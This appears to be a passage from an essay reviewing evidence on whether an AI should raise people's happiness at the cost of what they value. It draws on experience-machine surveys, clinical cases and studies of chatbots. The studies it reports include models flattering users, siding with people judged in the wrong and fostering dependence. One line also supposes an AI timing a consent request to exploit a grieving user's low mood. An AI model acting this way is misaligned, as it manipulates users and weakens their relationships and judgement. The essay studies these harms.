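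Basil Smith (2011) gave a more sympathetic explanation. A student who leaves the machine for Monaco loses her mother and her friends, and it isn't irrational to want to keep them. When Smith told a more varied group of people that they would have to start their lives over outside the machine, 71 per cent chose to stay in it. They seem to have wanted to keep the particular people they knew, or at least the experience of knowing them. They weren't choosing contact with reality, since their friends in the machine would be simulations.

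Weijers (2019) followed this up in *There's No Place Like Home* with online workers in the United States. He asked them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would supply enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 people asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. These figures suggest that ties to family and friends are a large part of what keeps people out of the machine, though almost a third would have stayed outside even without anyone they knew.

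Forty-two per cent accepted what Weijers calls a clean version of Nozick's machine, while only 16 per cent of his students had accepted the original. The new version promised freedom from illness and disability, and its respondents were not students in a lecture hall. Either difference could have affected the result, and a figure for how many people would plug in means little without the wording of the question.

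In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested many traits to see which predicted people's answers, and found that those who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. He described this as "fishing" because he had not corrected for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, Mara would have been more likely to accept a machine in the month after her sister's death than at most other times in her life, and an AI trying to get her consent could time its request accordingly.

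### Choosing for a stranger

In De Brigard's reversal, the machine is the status quo, so people who favour what they already have will favour the machine. Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice by inventing Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live entirely in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". Of 77 students, 55 per cent chose the machine.

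He reached this figure from the original 16 per cent in stages. Acceptance rose by about 16 percentage points when he removed features of Nozick's scenario that he thought irrelevant, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by another 12 when the stranger had already divided his life evenly. A year earlier, with slightly different wording, the even split had raised acceptance from 48 to 60 per cent. Attachment to the status quo therefore probably explains some refusals, but the even split, the only change that targets this attachment alone, accounts for less than a third of the total rise.

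Asking people to choose for a stranger reduces bias, but it also removes the attachments that could affect their choice. Students knew almost nothing about Boris except where he had enjoyed himself, so they had little besides pleasure to go on. If he had kept a bookshop open for his grandfather's sake, some of them might have told him to stay with it. An experiment designed this way can't measure how much people's attachments are worth to them.

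The machine also offered Boris a far more enjoyable life, and someone who cares about reality may still think enough pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

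The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would have wanted to tick. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation that fitted that answer, and that most wrote that reality matters in itself. Buscicchi (2021) raises a better objection, the freebie problem, in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, because she loses nothing by it and there is a 1 per cent chance that reality matters too.

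Rowland's result therefore shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, or at least thinks it might matter, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers's result suggests that about half of people give reality less weight than a much more enjoyable life. Both results are consistent with most people caring about both reality and enjoyment.

### Replacing the machine with a pill

Hindriks and Douven (2018) varied how people would get pleasant experiences. When they offered a machine that provided such experiences, 29 per cent of participants accepted. When the machine would instead save participants from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, 26 per cent accepted, which was not a significant difference. When they offered a daily pill, harmless to health, that would make experiences "almost exclusively pleasurable" for the rest of a person's life, 53 per cent accepted.

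De Brigard's prison scenario and the experiment that produced the 26 per cent figure both offered a choice between a bleak reality and a pleasant machine. When participants imagined already being in the machine, 87 per cent chose it, but only 26 per cent did when they imagined being outside it. Buscicchi takes this as evidence that people's choices depend on the status quo rather than on the amount of pleasure at stake. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios and samples differed, and a cell in a maximum security prison is easier to picture than a generally unpleasant future.

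Attachment to the status quo should put fewer people off the pill than off the machine, since someone who takes the pill keeps her home, her job and everyone she knows. But she also keeps her contact with reality, so either difference could explain the rise from 29 to 53 per cent. Buscicchi argues that the pill raises a separate question, whether people want their feelings to suit what is happening to them, and shouldn't count as a test of Nozick's argument.

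He is probably right, but that question is closer to the one Mara faces. Her AI is offering to change how she feels about a world that stays the same, not to put her in a tank. 47 per cent of people turned down a strong version of this offer, a pill that would presumably have made her enjoy her sister's funeral. Many more people might have accepted a pill that removed only the feelings they disowned, such as Mara's panic when the phone rings at night.

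### Happiness in ordinary decisions

Nobody has ever had to choose whether to enter an experience machine, but researchers have also studied choices that people do face. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options and asked people both which would make them happier and which they would choose. One pair compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six.

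People usually said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. But more people said they would choose the better-paid job than said it would make them happier. Across the scenarios, expected effects on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for how happy they expected to be.

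These answers don't depend on imagining impossible technology. They suggest that an AI that chose whatever would make people happiest would usually agree with their own choices but sometimes overrule them. It would overrule Mara if she expected to be happier without the shop but meant to keep it anyway. The study can't show whether keeping it would be a mistake. A sense of purpose may well be worth giving up some happiness for, but a person who gives up sleep for status might come to agree with the AI.

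*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, intelligence and length of life they would want if they could have any amount. One study surveyed 2,392 people, and another surveyed 6,239 people in 27 countries. Many people chose well below the maximum. Typical ideals were around three quarters of it, and the usual ideal lifespan was about 90 years. People in countries shaped by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, which treat good and bad as interdependent, wanted less than people elsewhere.

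This counts against the assumption that everyone wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that learned the ideal level in one country could easily overshoot it in another. It is weaker evidence that people would reject greater happiness once they had experienced it. Someone who ticks 75 on a scale may imagine that a higher score means exhausting cheerfulness, or may just dislike extreme answers. Pearce could also say that people who have never felt anything like the recalibrated moods he describes don't know what they are declining.

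### A carefree life as a pet

In November 2026 the scientist Ruxandra Teslo described a Blue Rose Research poll that directly asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures with AI. According to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and the rest were unsure. The poll also found that 68 per cent thought humans should make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

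One question compared the future to the life of well-cared-for pet dogs. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) paraphrases it as a life of bliss without material worries, in which AI does nearly all the work and makes nearly all the decisions. About two thirds of respondents reportedly rejected this. About six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm, which may be the question behind Teslo's 59 per cent figure.

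With 2,000 respondents, chance would shift a figure like 65 per cent by only about two points either way. How the respondents were recruited could matter more. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,265 people through online panels in December 2025, and this method can miss people who would never join a panel.

The wording is a bigger worry, because few people like being compared to a dog, and some may have rejected the comparison more than the life. More people might have accepted the same loss of control if it had been described as a long and comfortable retirement. Wording may also help explain why 58 per cent of Blue Rose's respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it.

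The pet question helps test whether people oppose a world without work only because they fear having no income. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans, in which people wanted the gains from AI to be broadly and equally shared. The pet's life removes the worry about money, yet about as many people rejected it as rejected a world without work.

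They can't have been defending contact with reality either, because a pet dog has plenty of it. But a pet has no say in what happens, and that is closer to Nozick's complaint about machines that live our lives for us. Teslo reads the poll as a rejection of AI "gone right", which seems fair about control. But the question combined bliss with powerlessness, so it doesn't show that people would refuse the bliss if they could keep control.

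All these answers could also partly reflect status quo bias, since each future would replace the life people have now. A reversed version of the poll would ask respondents to imagine that humans had always lived in comfort under a kind AI, and then ask whether they would switch to a life with jobs, mortgages and elections. If they responded like De Brigard's students, many would decline.

### From choices to values

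Even a perfectly worded survey couldn't establish what is good for people. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about money isn't necessarily making a mistake. Surveys can still support a weaker argument. If people still value reality after researchers account for every bias, the best explanation may be that reality is valuable. Hedonists have other explanations, such as evolution, and survey results can't settle which explanation is right.

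The surveys do bear directly on whether an AI would preserve what people value. An AI that gave no weight to reality, purpose or control would destroy things that most respondents valued at least a little. The surveys are much less help with how much of each people would trade for happiness, because the answers changed with nearly every rewording. They are no help with Mara in particular, because the fact that 53 per cent of respondents would take the pill doesn't give an AI permission to give it to her secretly.

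All the answers are also hypothetical. Smith objected that people filling in a questionnaire are not in the state of mind of someone facing the real choice. Buscicchi considers this an advantage, arguing that people think more clearly when nothing is at stake. That may be true when testing a philosophical argument, but Smith's objection is more convincing when predicting how Mara would respond to a real offer at three in the morning.

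People also can't report what they would want after a change they have only imagined. De Brigard's students come closest, because they imagined that they were already living in the machine, but no machine had altered their minds when they answered. Their answers still suggest that, if people tend to hold on to whatever life they have, most will want to keep the one an AI has given them, including many who would have refused it beforehand.

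## People who lost pain or emotion

De Brigard's students imagined a changed life, but some people already live with changes like the ones Mara's AI offers. A few were born unable to feel pain. Others have lost some of their emotions because of a drug or a brain injury, or have an electrode in the brain that can lift their mood within seconds. We can at least ask what these people still care about, though no well-meaning AI designed their changes.

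### Born without pain

In people with congenital insensitivity to pain, the nerves that detect damage don't work or never developed. The condition is rare, and *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) reports fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom. Many people with the condition have normal intelligence and a normal sense of touch, but they injure themselves repeatedly.

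*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with one genetic form of congenital insensitivity to pain, four of them from the same family. All five had lost the ends of fingers or toes after small injuries became infected. Three had bitten off the tips of their tongues as children, two had no useful sight in one eye, and one had lost a leg below the knee.

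The Scientist's *Life without Pain* quotes the claim that people who can't feel pain "rarely make it past age 25". Zhang's patients were between 23 and 57, though doctors can only examine adults who have survived. Schon and colleagues report that few males with the condition are older than 20, and connect this with risk-taking, extreme sports and picking fights. Some of the harm has other causes. Some forms of the condition also stop people sweating, so they can die of overheating, and Zhang's patients were unusually prone to infection for reasons nobody understands.

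Other warnings can partly replace pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes a British girl who bit her fingers when she was teething and showed no distress. By age five she had learned not to, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. An AI that monitored her body could probably spot injuries sooner than her parents. But a young man who feels no pain and picks fights presumably already knows that fights break bones. Pain would also have given him a strong reason to stop. To replace pain, an AI's warnings would have to be about as hard to ignore.

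None of this suggests that people without pain care less about anything. Zhang's patients had a full range of emotions, including painful ones. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* (Danziger and Willer, 2005) describes a woman with the condition who had felt pain only once in her life. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she had a headache that felt like an enormous weight on her head. We can't be sure grief caused the headache, but she clearly hadn't needed a lifetime of bodily pain to grieve. Pearce's critics mostly defend emotional pain, and these cases give them no reason to defend Mara's back pain too.

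People born without pain can't say whether they would miss it. The closest comparison is a woman who first felt pain as an adult. *Case Report* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a 37-year-old who had never felt pain and who fractured her pelvis, probably during a painless labour. Nobody noticed the fracture for two months. Her injuries left her with electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She went to a pain clinic to get rid of these sensations, but still had them six years after the birth. She didn't welcome pain as something her life had lacked. But her pain, much like Mara's, was chronic and had outlasted its use as a warning, so her case is weak evidence about how people would value the pain of touching a stove.

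A drug may be able to restore some of the missing pain temporarily. Minett and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, gave a 39-year-old woman with the condition naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids. She noticed none of the brief pulses of painful heat on her forearm without the drug, but 80 per cent of them with it. While on naloxone, she also felt pain in a leg she had broken several times. An AI could use something similar to search for injuries, although Schon and colleagues warn that it might expose a person to the pain of all her old injuries at once.

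### Recognising pain in other people

If Mara never felt bodily pain again, she might become worse at noticing it in her customers. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, found that people born unable to feel pain understood descriptions of painful situations as well as other people did, and recognised pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out, on average they rated the injuries as less painful than other viewers did and found the clips less upsetting. Greater emotional empathy was linked to higher pain ratings only among the people who couldn't feel pain.

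Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without it while they watched others in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two areas researchers associate with feeling pain became active in both groups. Empathy was associated with greater activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the people with the condition. Danziger told Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, that empathy is "far from automatic" for them. They may understand the pain of a broken leg by thinking of emotional pain they have felt.

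If that is right, an AI should be wary of assuming that each removal has a separate effect. Someone who had lost only bodily pain could still use her memories of grief to understand an injured friend, and someone who had lost only grief could use her memories of toothache to understand a grieving one. A person who had never felt either might find both kinds of suffering hard to understand. Nobody has studied such a person, and this is a guess from a small number of scans.

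Losing pain could also affect people differently from never having had it. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, people who could normally feel pain had weaker brain responses to other people's pain when hypnosis had dulled their own. A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily make someone less kind. Being in pain also doesn't reliably make people kinder. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, chronic pain was associated with less inclination to respond helpfully to others. But all the women with chronic pain interviewed for *It's probably like a web* said that it had increased their empathy. Ending Mara's back pain might change how she responds to other people, but we can't predict in which direction.

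### Jo Cameron

At 66, Jo Cameron had a hand operation in Inverness that is usually very painful afterwards. She took nothing stronger than paracetamol and rated her pain at zero. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. One of her hips had badly degenerated without hurting. She often noticed she was burning herself only when she smelled her own flesh, and Scotch bonnet chillies left only a "pleasant glow" in her mouth.

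She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Habib and colleagues describe a talkative, happy and optimistic woman who lives with her husband and has two children. She reportedly has firm political opinions. Pearce has no better example than Cameron, who has lived for decades with very little pain or fear and doesn't seem indifferent to anything.

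Pearce's gradients of bliss would keep the body's warnings and remove only their unpleasantness, but Cameron often gets no warning. She has scars on her arms and hands, and she needed a new hip before she knew anything was seriously wrong. She also forgets words mid-sentence, which may be another effect of her unusual biology. A questionnaire about worry and hopelessness can't measure how deeply she feels a death. She might grieve without becoming depressed, or she might be a little like Moller's Super-resilient.

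Cameron's body is slow to break down anandamide, a substance it makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Anandamide is normally broken down by an enzyme called FAAH. She inherited a common variant that makes this enzyme less active and a rare deletion in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

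*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) shows that the deletion removes a piece of DNA that boosts the gene for FAAH, and allows a build-up of chemical tags that switch the gene off. Many other genes were affected too. In Cameron's skin cells, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in four other women's, and 348 were less than half as active. *BDNF*, a gene linked to mood, was ten times as active.

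Some of these differences would turn up between any one woman and four others, and findings in skin cells may not hold in brain cells. Still, an engineer couldn't assume that one small edit would reproduce Cameron's temperament. Drug companies have already tried the simplest approach, blocking FAAH. None of their drugs has succeeded as a painkiller in human trials, and one caused fatal brain damage, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH.

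### Blunted emotion

Many people who take antidepressants find that good feelings fade along with bad ones. When Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people being treated for depression, 46 per cent reported emotional blunting. In a survey of 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants (Read and colleagues, 2014), 60 per cent said they had felt emotionally numb and 39 per cent said they had cared less about other people, although more than four fifths said the drugs had reduced their depression.

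The 39 per cent is a reason to worry that removing painful emotions would also make people care less. But depression can also make people numb and withdrawn, and neither survey could fully separate the drug's effects from those of the illness. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* by studying people who weren't depressed. They gave 32 volunteers escitalopram, a common antidepressant, and 34 a placebo, for an average of 26 days.

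In one task, volunteers chose between options, one of which usually won, and had to adapt when the winning option changed. Langley and colleagues fitted their choices to a model much like the one that AI researchers use for human judges. In place of the rationality level *β*, it has a reinforcement sensitivity, *τ*, which is how strongly a person's choice depends on what she has learned to expect from each option. The drug lowered *τ* by an estimated 2.77. If a person expected 0.6 more from the better option, a fall in her *τ* from 5 to 2.23 would mean that she picked it 79 per cent of the time instead of 95. She would learn just as quickly which option was better, but what she learned would affect her choices less.

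A second task gave a similar result. The drug had no significant effect on memory, attention or moral judgement, but volunteers who took it reported more difficulty reaching orgasm. Langley and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity may be what patients experience as blunting. The evidence for this inference is fragile. The estimate of 2.77 has a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.3, and the groups did not differ reliably in the number of errors they made. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* describes a similar experiment with 64 volunteers, in which the drug reduced learning from punishment. Someone affected in that way might feel better but also repeat more of her mistakes.

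If Mara took the drug and became less reliable about opening the shop, an AI couldn't tell from her choices alone whether she now cared less about it or had become worse at acting on what she cared about.

The trial also somewhat supports the worry that if recalibration shrank the gaps between people's feelings, those feelings would guide them less well. Pearce could reply that nobody designed escitalopram to make healthy people blissful. Cameron's case supports him, since she seems to have no trouble caring about how things turn out, but she is one person, while Read's 39 per cent represents several hundred people.

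### Knowing without feeling

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, helps people use emotions in making decisions. Surgeons removed a tumour from this area in a 35-year-old accountant whom Eslinger and Damasio (1985) call EVR. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a risky business and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. Damasio reports that EVR could think of many sensible ways to handle a social problem and then say that he still wouldn't know what to do.

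Bechara and colleagues (1997) had six patients with similar damage and ten healthy people play a card game. Each card paid $100 in two of the four decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carried losses. Overall, ten cards from a $100 deck lost $250, while ten from a $50 deck gained $250. Healthy players moved to the $50 decks. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad and could explain why, but kept choosing from them.

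This is weaker evidence than it looks against removing people's emotions to correct their reasoning. Fellows and Farah (2005) found that similar patients played normally when the large losses came early in the game. The high-paying decks usually look best at first, so the patients may have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Brain injuries can also damage several abilities at once, so we can't tell how much of EVR's ruin came from lost emotion and how much from losing another ability that depends on the same tissue.

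Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with this kind of damage. Their answers were mostly normal, but they were more likely than other people to approve of a terrible personal act that would save a greater number of lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. Even if they had lost a bias, as a utilitarian might say, they had not become more rational in general. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had patients play a game in which one player offers the other a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the offer is refused. The patients turned down more unfair offers than other people did, giving up money they could have had. The damage seems to reduce guilt and compassion while leaving people quick to anger.

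These patients' cases support Pearce's critics more strongly than any case of someone born without pain. The patients still knew what people value, but that knowledge no longer reliably motivated them. Pearce doesn't propose removing all emotions, though, so their cases are a better warning about an AI that treated Mara's loyalty and grief as noise in her reasoning.

### More happiness on request

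*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a 33-year-old German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and a doctor was adjusting the voltage. At four volts, the man felt as happy as he could imagine and had no anxiety. At five, the feeling was almost too much and his anxiety came back. They settled on three, which left his mood roughly normal. The next day, before going home, he asked the doctor to turn it up so he could be a little happier.

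The doctor refused. Synofzik and colleagues argue that doctors needn't raise the current beyond what treats the illness just because a patient wants them to. The doctor also worried that a permanently elated man couldn't feel any better when something good happened. Pearce also objects to uniform bliss, so he could accept that point and recommend a setting that raised the man's mood but let it vary.

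The man's request is weaker evidence than it seems, because brains produce wanting and liking in partly separate ways, so wanting more of something doesn't always mean enjoying it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleague Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Mice with too much dopamine worked harder than normal mice for sweet food but didn't seem to like it more.

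In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode meant to relieve her chronic pain. It also gave her erotic feelings, and she began using it all day. She neglected her family and stopped washing, and the finger she used to turn the dial developed an open sore. Sometimes she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, but she soon demanded it back. An AI that counted her requests as evidence of happiness would have given it to her. Berridge suspects that electrodes like hers often produce more wanting than pleasure. If so, she was close to being a real user of Parfit's drug, with a craving she could satisfy at any moment and little reason to be glad of it.

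The German man was in a much better state to judge. He had tried several settings, could describe how each one felt, and asked for a small increase while his mood was close to normal. An AI that simply followed his wishes would have agreed, and it isn't obvious that this would have harmed him. But he had spent only minutes at four volts. Nobody found out whether bad news about someone he loved would still have troubled him after a month at that setting, the point on which Pearce and his critics disagree.

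## Studies of AI systems that please their users

No AI can yet raise someone's mood as directly as the German man's electrode did. But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and developers train chatbots partly on which replies people like. If pleasing people can conflict with serving what they value, some of that conflict should already be visible.

### Flattery and apologies

Suppose Mara's best friend tells her to sell the shop, and Mara stops answering the friend's calls. She asks a chatbot whether she is in the wrong. A chatbot trained to please might take her side whatever she has done. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

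Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. A fair judge would sometimes disagree with the forum too, so this figure alone proves little. But on about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models also approved of people's actions far more often than human advisers, who approved in 39 per cent of cases.

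The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had condemned and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered participants scored than the criticised ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

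| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had been criticised, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those flattered. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use the same chatbot again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't make it less persuasive.

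The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the criticism may have caused much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues tried writing neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The real quarrels were also ambiguous, and the critical chatbot condemned everybody, so it may have persuaded some people to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

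The flattery may not have changed what anyone valued. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Mara got such a reply, she might care about her friend as much as ever but not think about how the friend felt. She would then be less likely to ring her friend, and might lose a friendship she still valued. The experiments measured only what participants intended to do, and nobody followed them afterwards to see whether this happened.

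### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

People also use chatbots for company, and a single conversation can't show whether that is good for them. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model by adding a pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest were formal and distant.

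At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. But those who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which looks like a mild form of the split between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses personal matters.

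"Wanting" may be too strong a word for what the study measured, which was mainly how sad people felt when a conversation ended. People can be sad to say goodbye without craving anything, and the increase came largely in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. In the largest group, 45 per cent of participants, liking and wanting the AI increased together, as they do with a new friend.

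The warm chatbots apparently didn't do participants the good that a new friend usually would. People felt about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage also shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Participants assigned to discuss their feelings ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics.

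The politics group even seemed to benefit, with better emotional health after a month than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random, so something else may explain the difference. If the benefit is real, a developer who relied on users' first impressions would have chosen the wrong conversations, because people found the helpful ones less engaging at first.

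### Loneliness with and without AI

In an earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned them to nine groups, each with a different combination of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

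*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might have led some of them to talk more. Each was also paid $100 to take part, so they weren't typical of people who seek out a chatbot for comfort.

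One result suggests that a more appealing chatbot doesn't always do more harm. People who used the engaging voice spent about six minutes a day with the chatbot, while text users spent just over four. But at similar levels of use, the voice users were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. These advantages faded among the heaviest users.

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that the larger trial lacked. It studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student exchanged daily messages with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen new student, or wrote a sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a stranger and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. The researchers had designed the chatbot to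 be a good listener but gave the stranger no such instructions.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a less encouraging result. The research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot could feel good and still leave people lonelier.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time with them. The effect on loneliness was small and only just statistically significant, and participants may have expected to feel better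 without AI.

In this experiment, 84 per cent of the participants used AI mainly to get things done, and few were looking for a companion. Without AI, they asked other people for help, as Mara might. If an AI handled her accounts perfectly, she would have no reason to ask the retired bookkeeper who comes in on Thursdays, and she might lose his company even though nobody had flattered her or changed her mind. She would be unlikely to complain, because the AI had done exactly what she asked.

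Li and colleagues say in their abstract that brief conversations with chatbots have been shown to help people immediately, and Kirk and colleagues also measured a lift in mood. Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a general-purpose assistant, so their results may not apply to AI trained to provide therapy. The trials give much more reason to doubt that a friendly general-purpose chatbot relieves loneliness over several weeks than to doubt that any AI could.

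### Companions outside the laboratory

Experiments can show a chatbot's effects, but the researchers set how participants use it. Surveys cover people who chose to use an AI companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

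This is only a correlation. AI companions may make young people lonelier, lonely young people may look for companions, or something else, like moving to a new town, may cause both. The survey also found that about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Since 33 per cent had used an AI companion, at least 26 per cent had done so and had such a friend. That is at least three quarters of those who had used a companion, so a lack of close human friends doesn't explain why most of them used AI.

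Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people design their own chatbots. Of these users, 244 also donated data. Some of those who confided in chatbots about personal problems felt worse. The study has the same limitation, though, as these users may have confided because things were already getting worse.

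### Handing over decisions

An AI can also please people by making their decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

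By this definition, relying on an AI isn't harmful in itself. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where she wants. Mara could likewise let Claude write to her suppliers without losing anything she cares about. But if Claude wrote her apology to her friend and she sent it unread, the friend might receive an apology Mara didn't mean.

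Some users asked Claude for every message to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few sent such messages and regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users had usually asked for the scripts, and Claude provided them without asking what they wanted to say.

Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of giving the user false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 of replacing the user's value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 of leading the user to act against their own values. But risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people's values matter most. Around 8 per cent of these carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

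These figures are rough. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a Claude model sorted the conversations. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could rate a severe case as moderate and still count as agreeing. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs of actual false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,000 and of regretted actions in about 1 in 5,500. They could find these only when users mentioned them in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

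### How users rated those conversations

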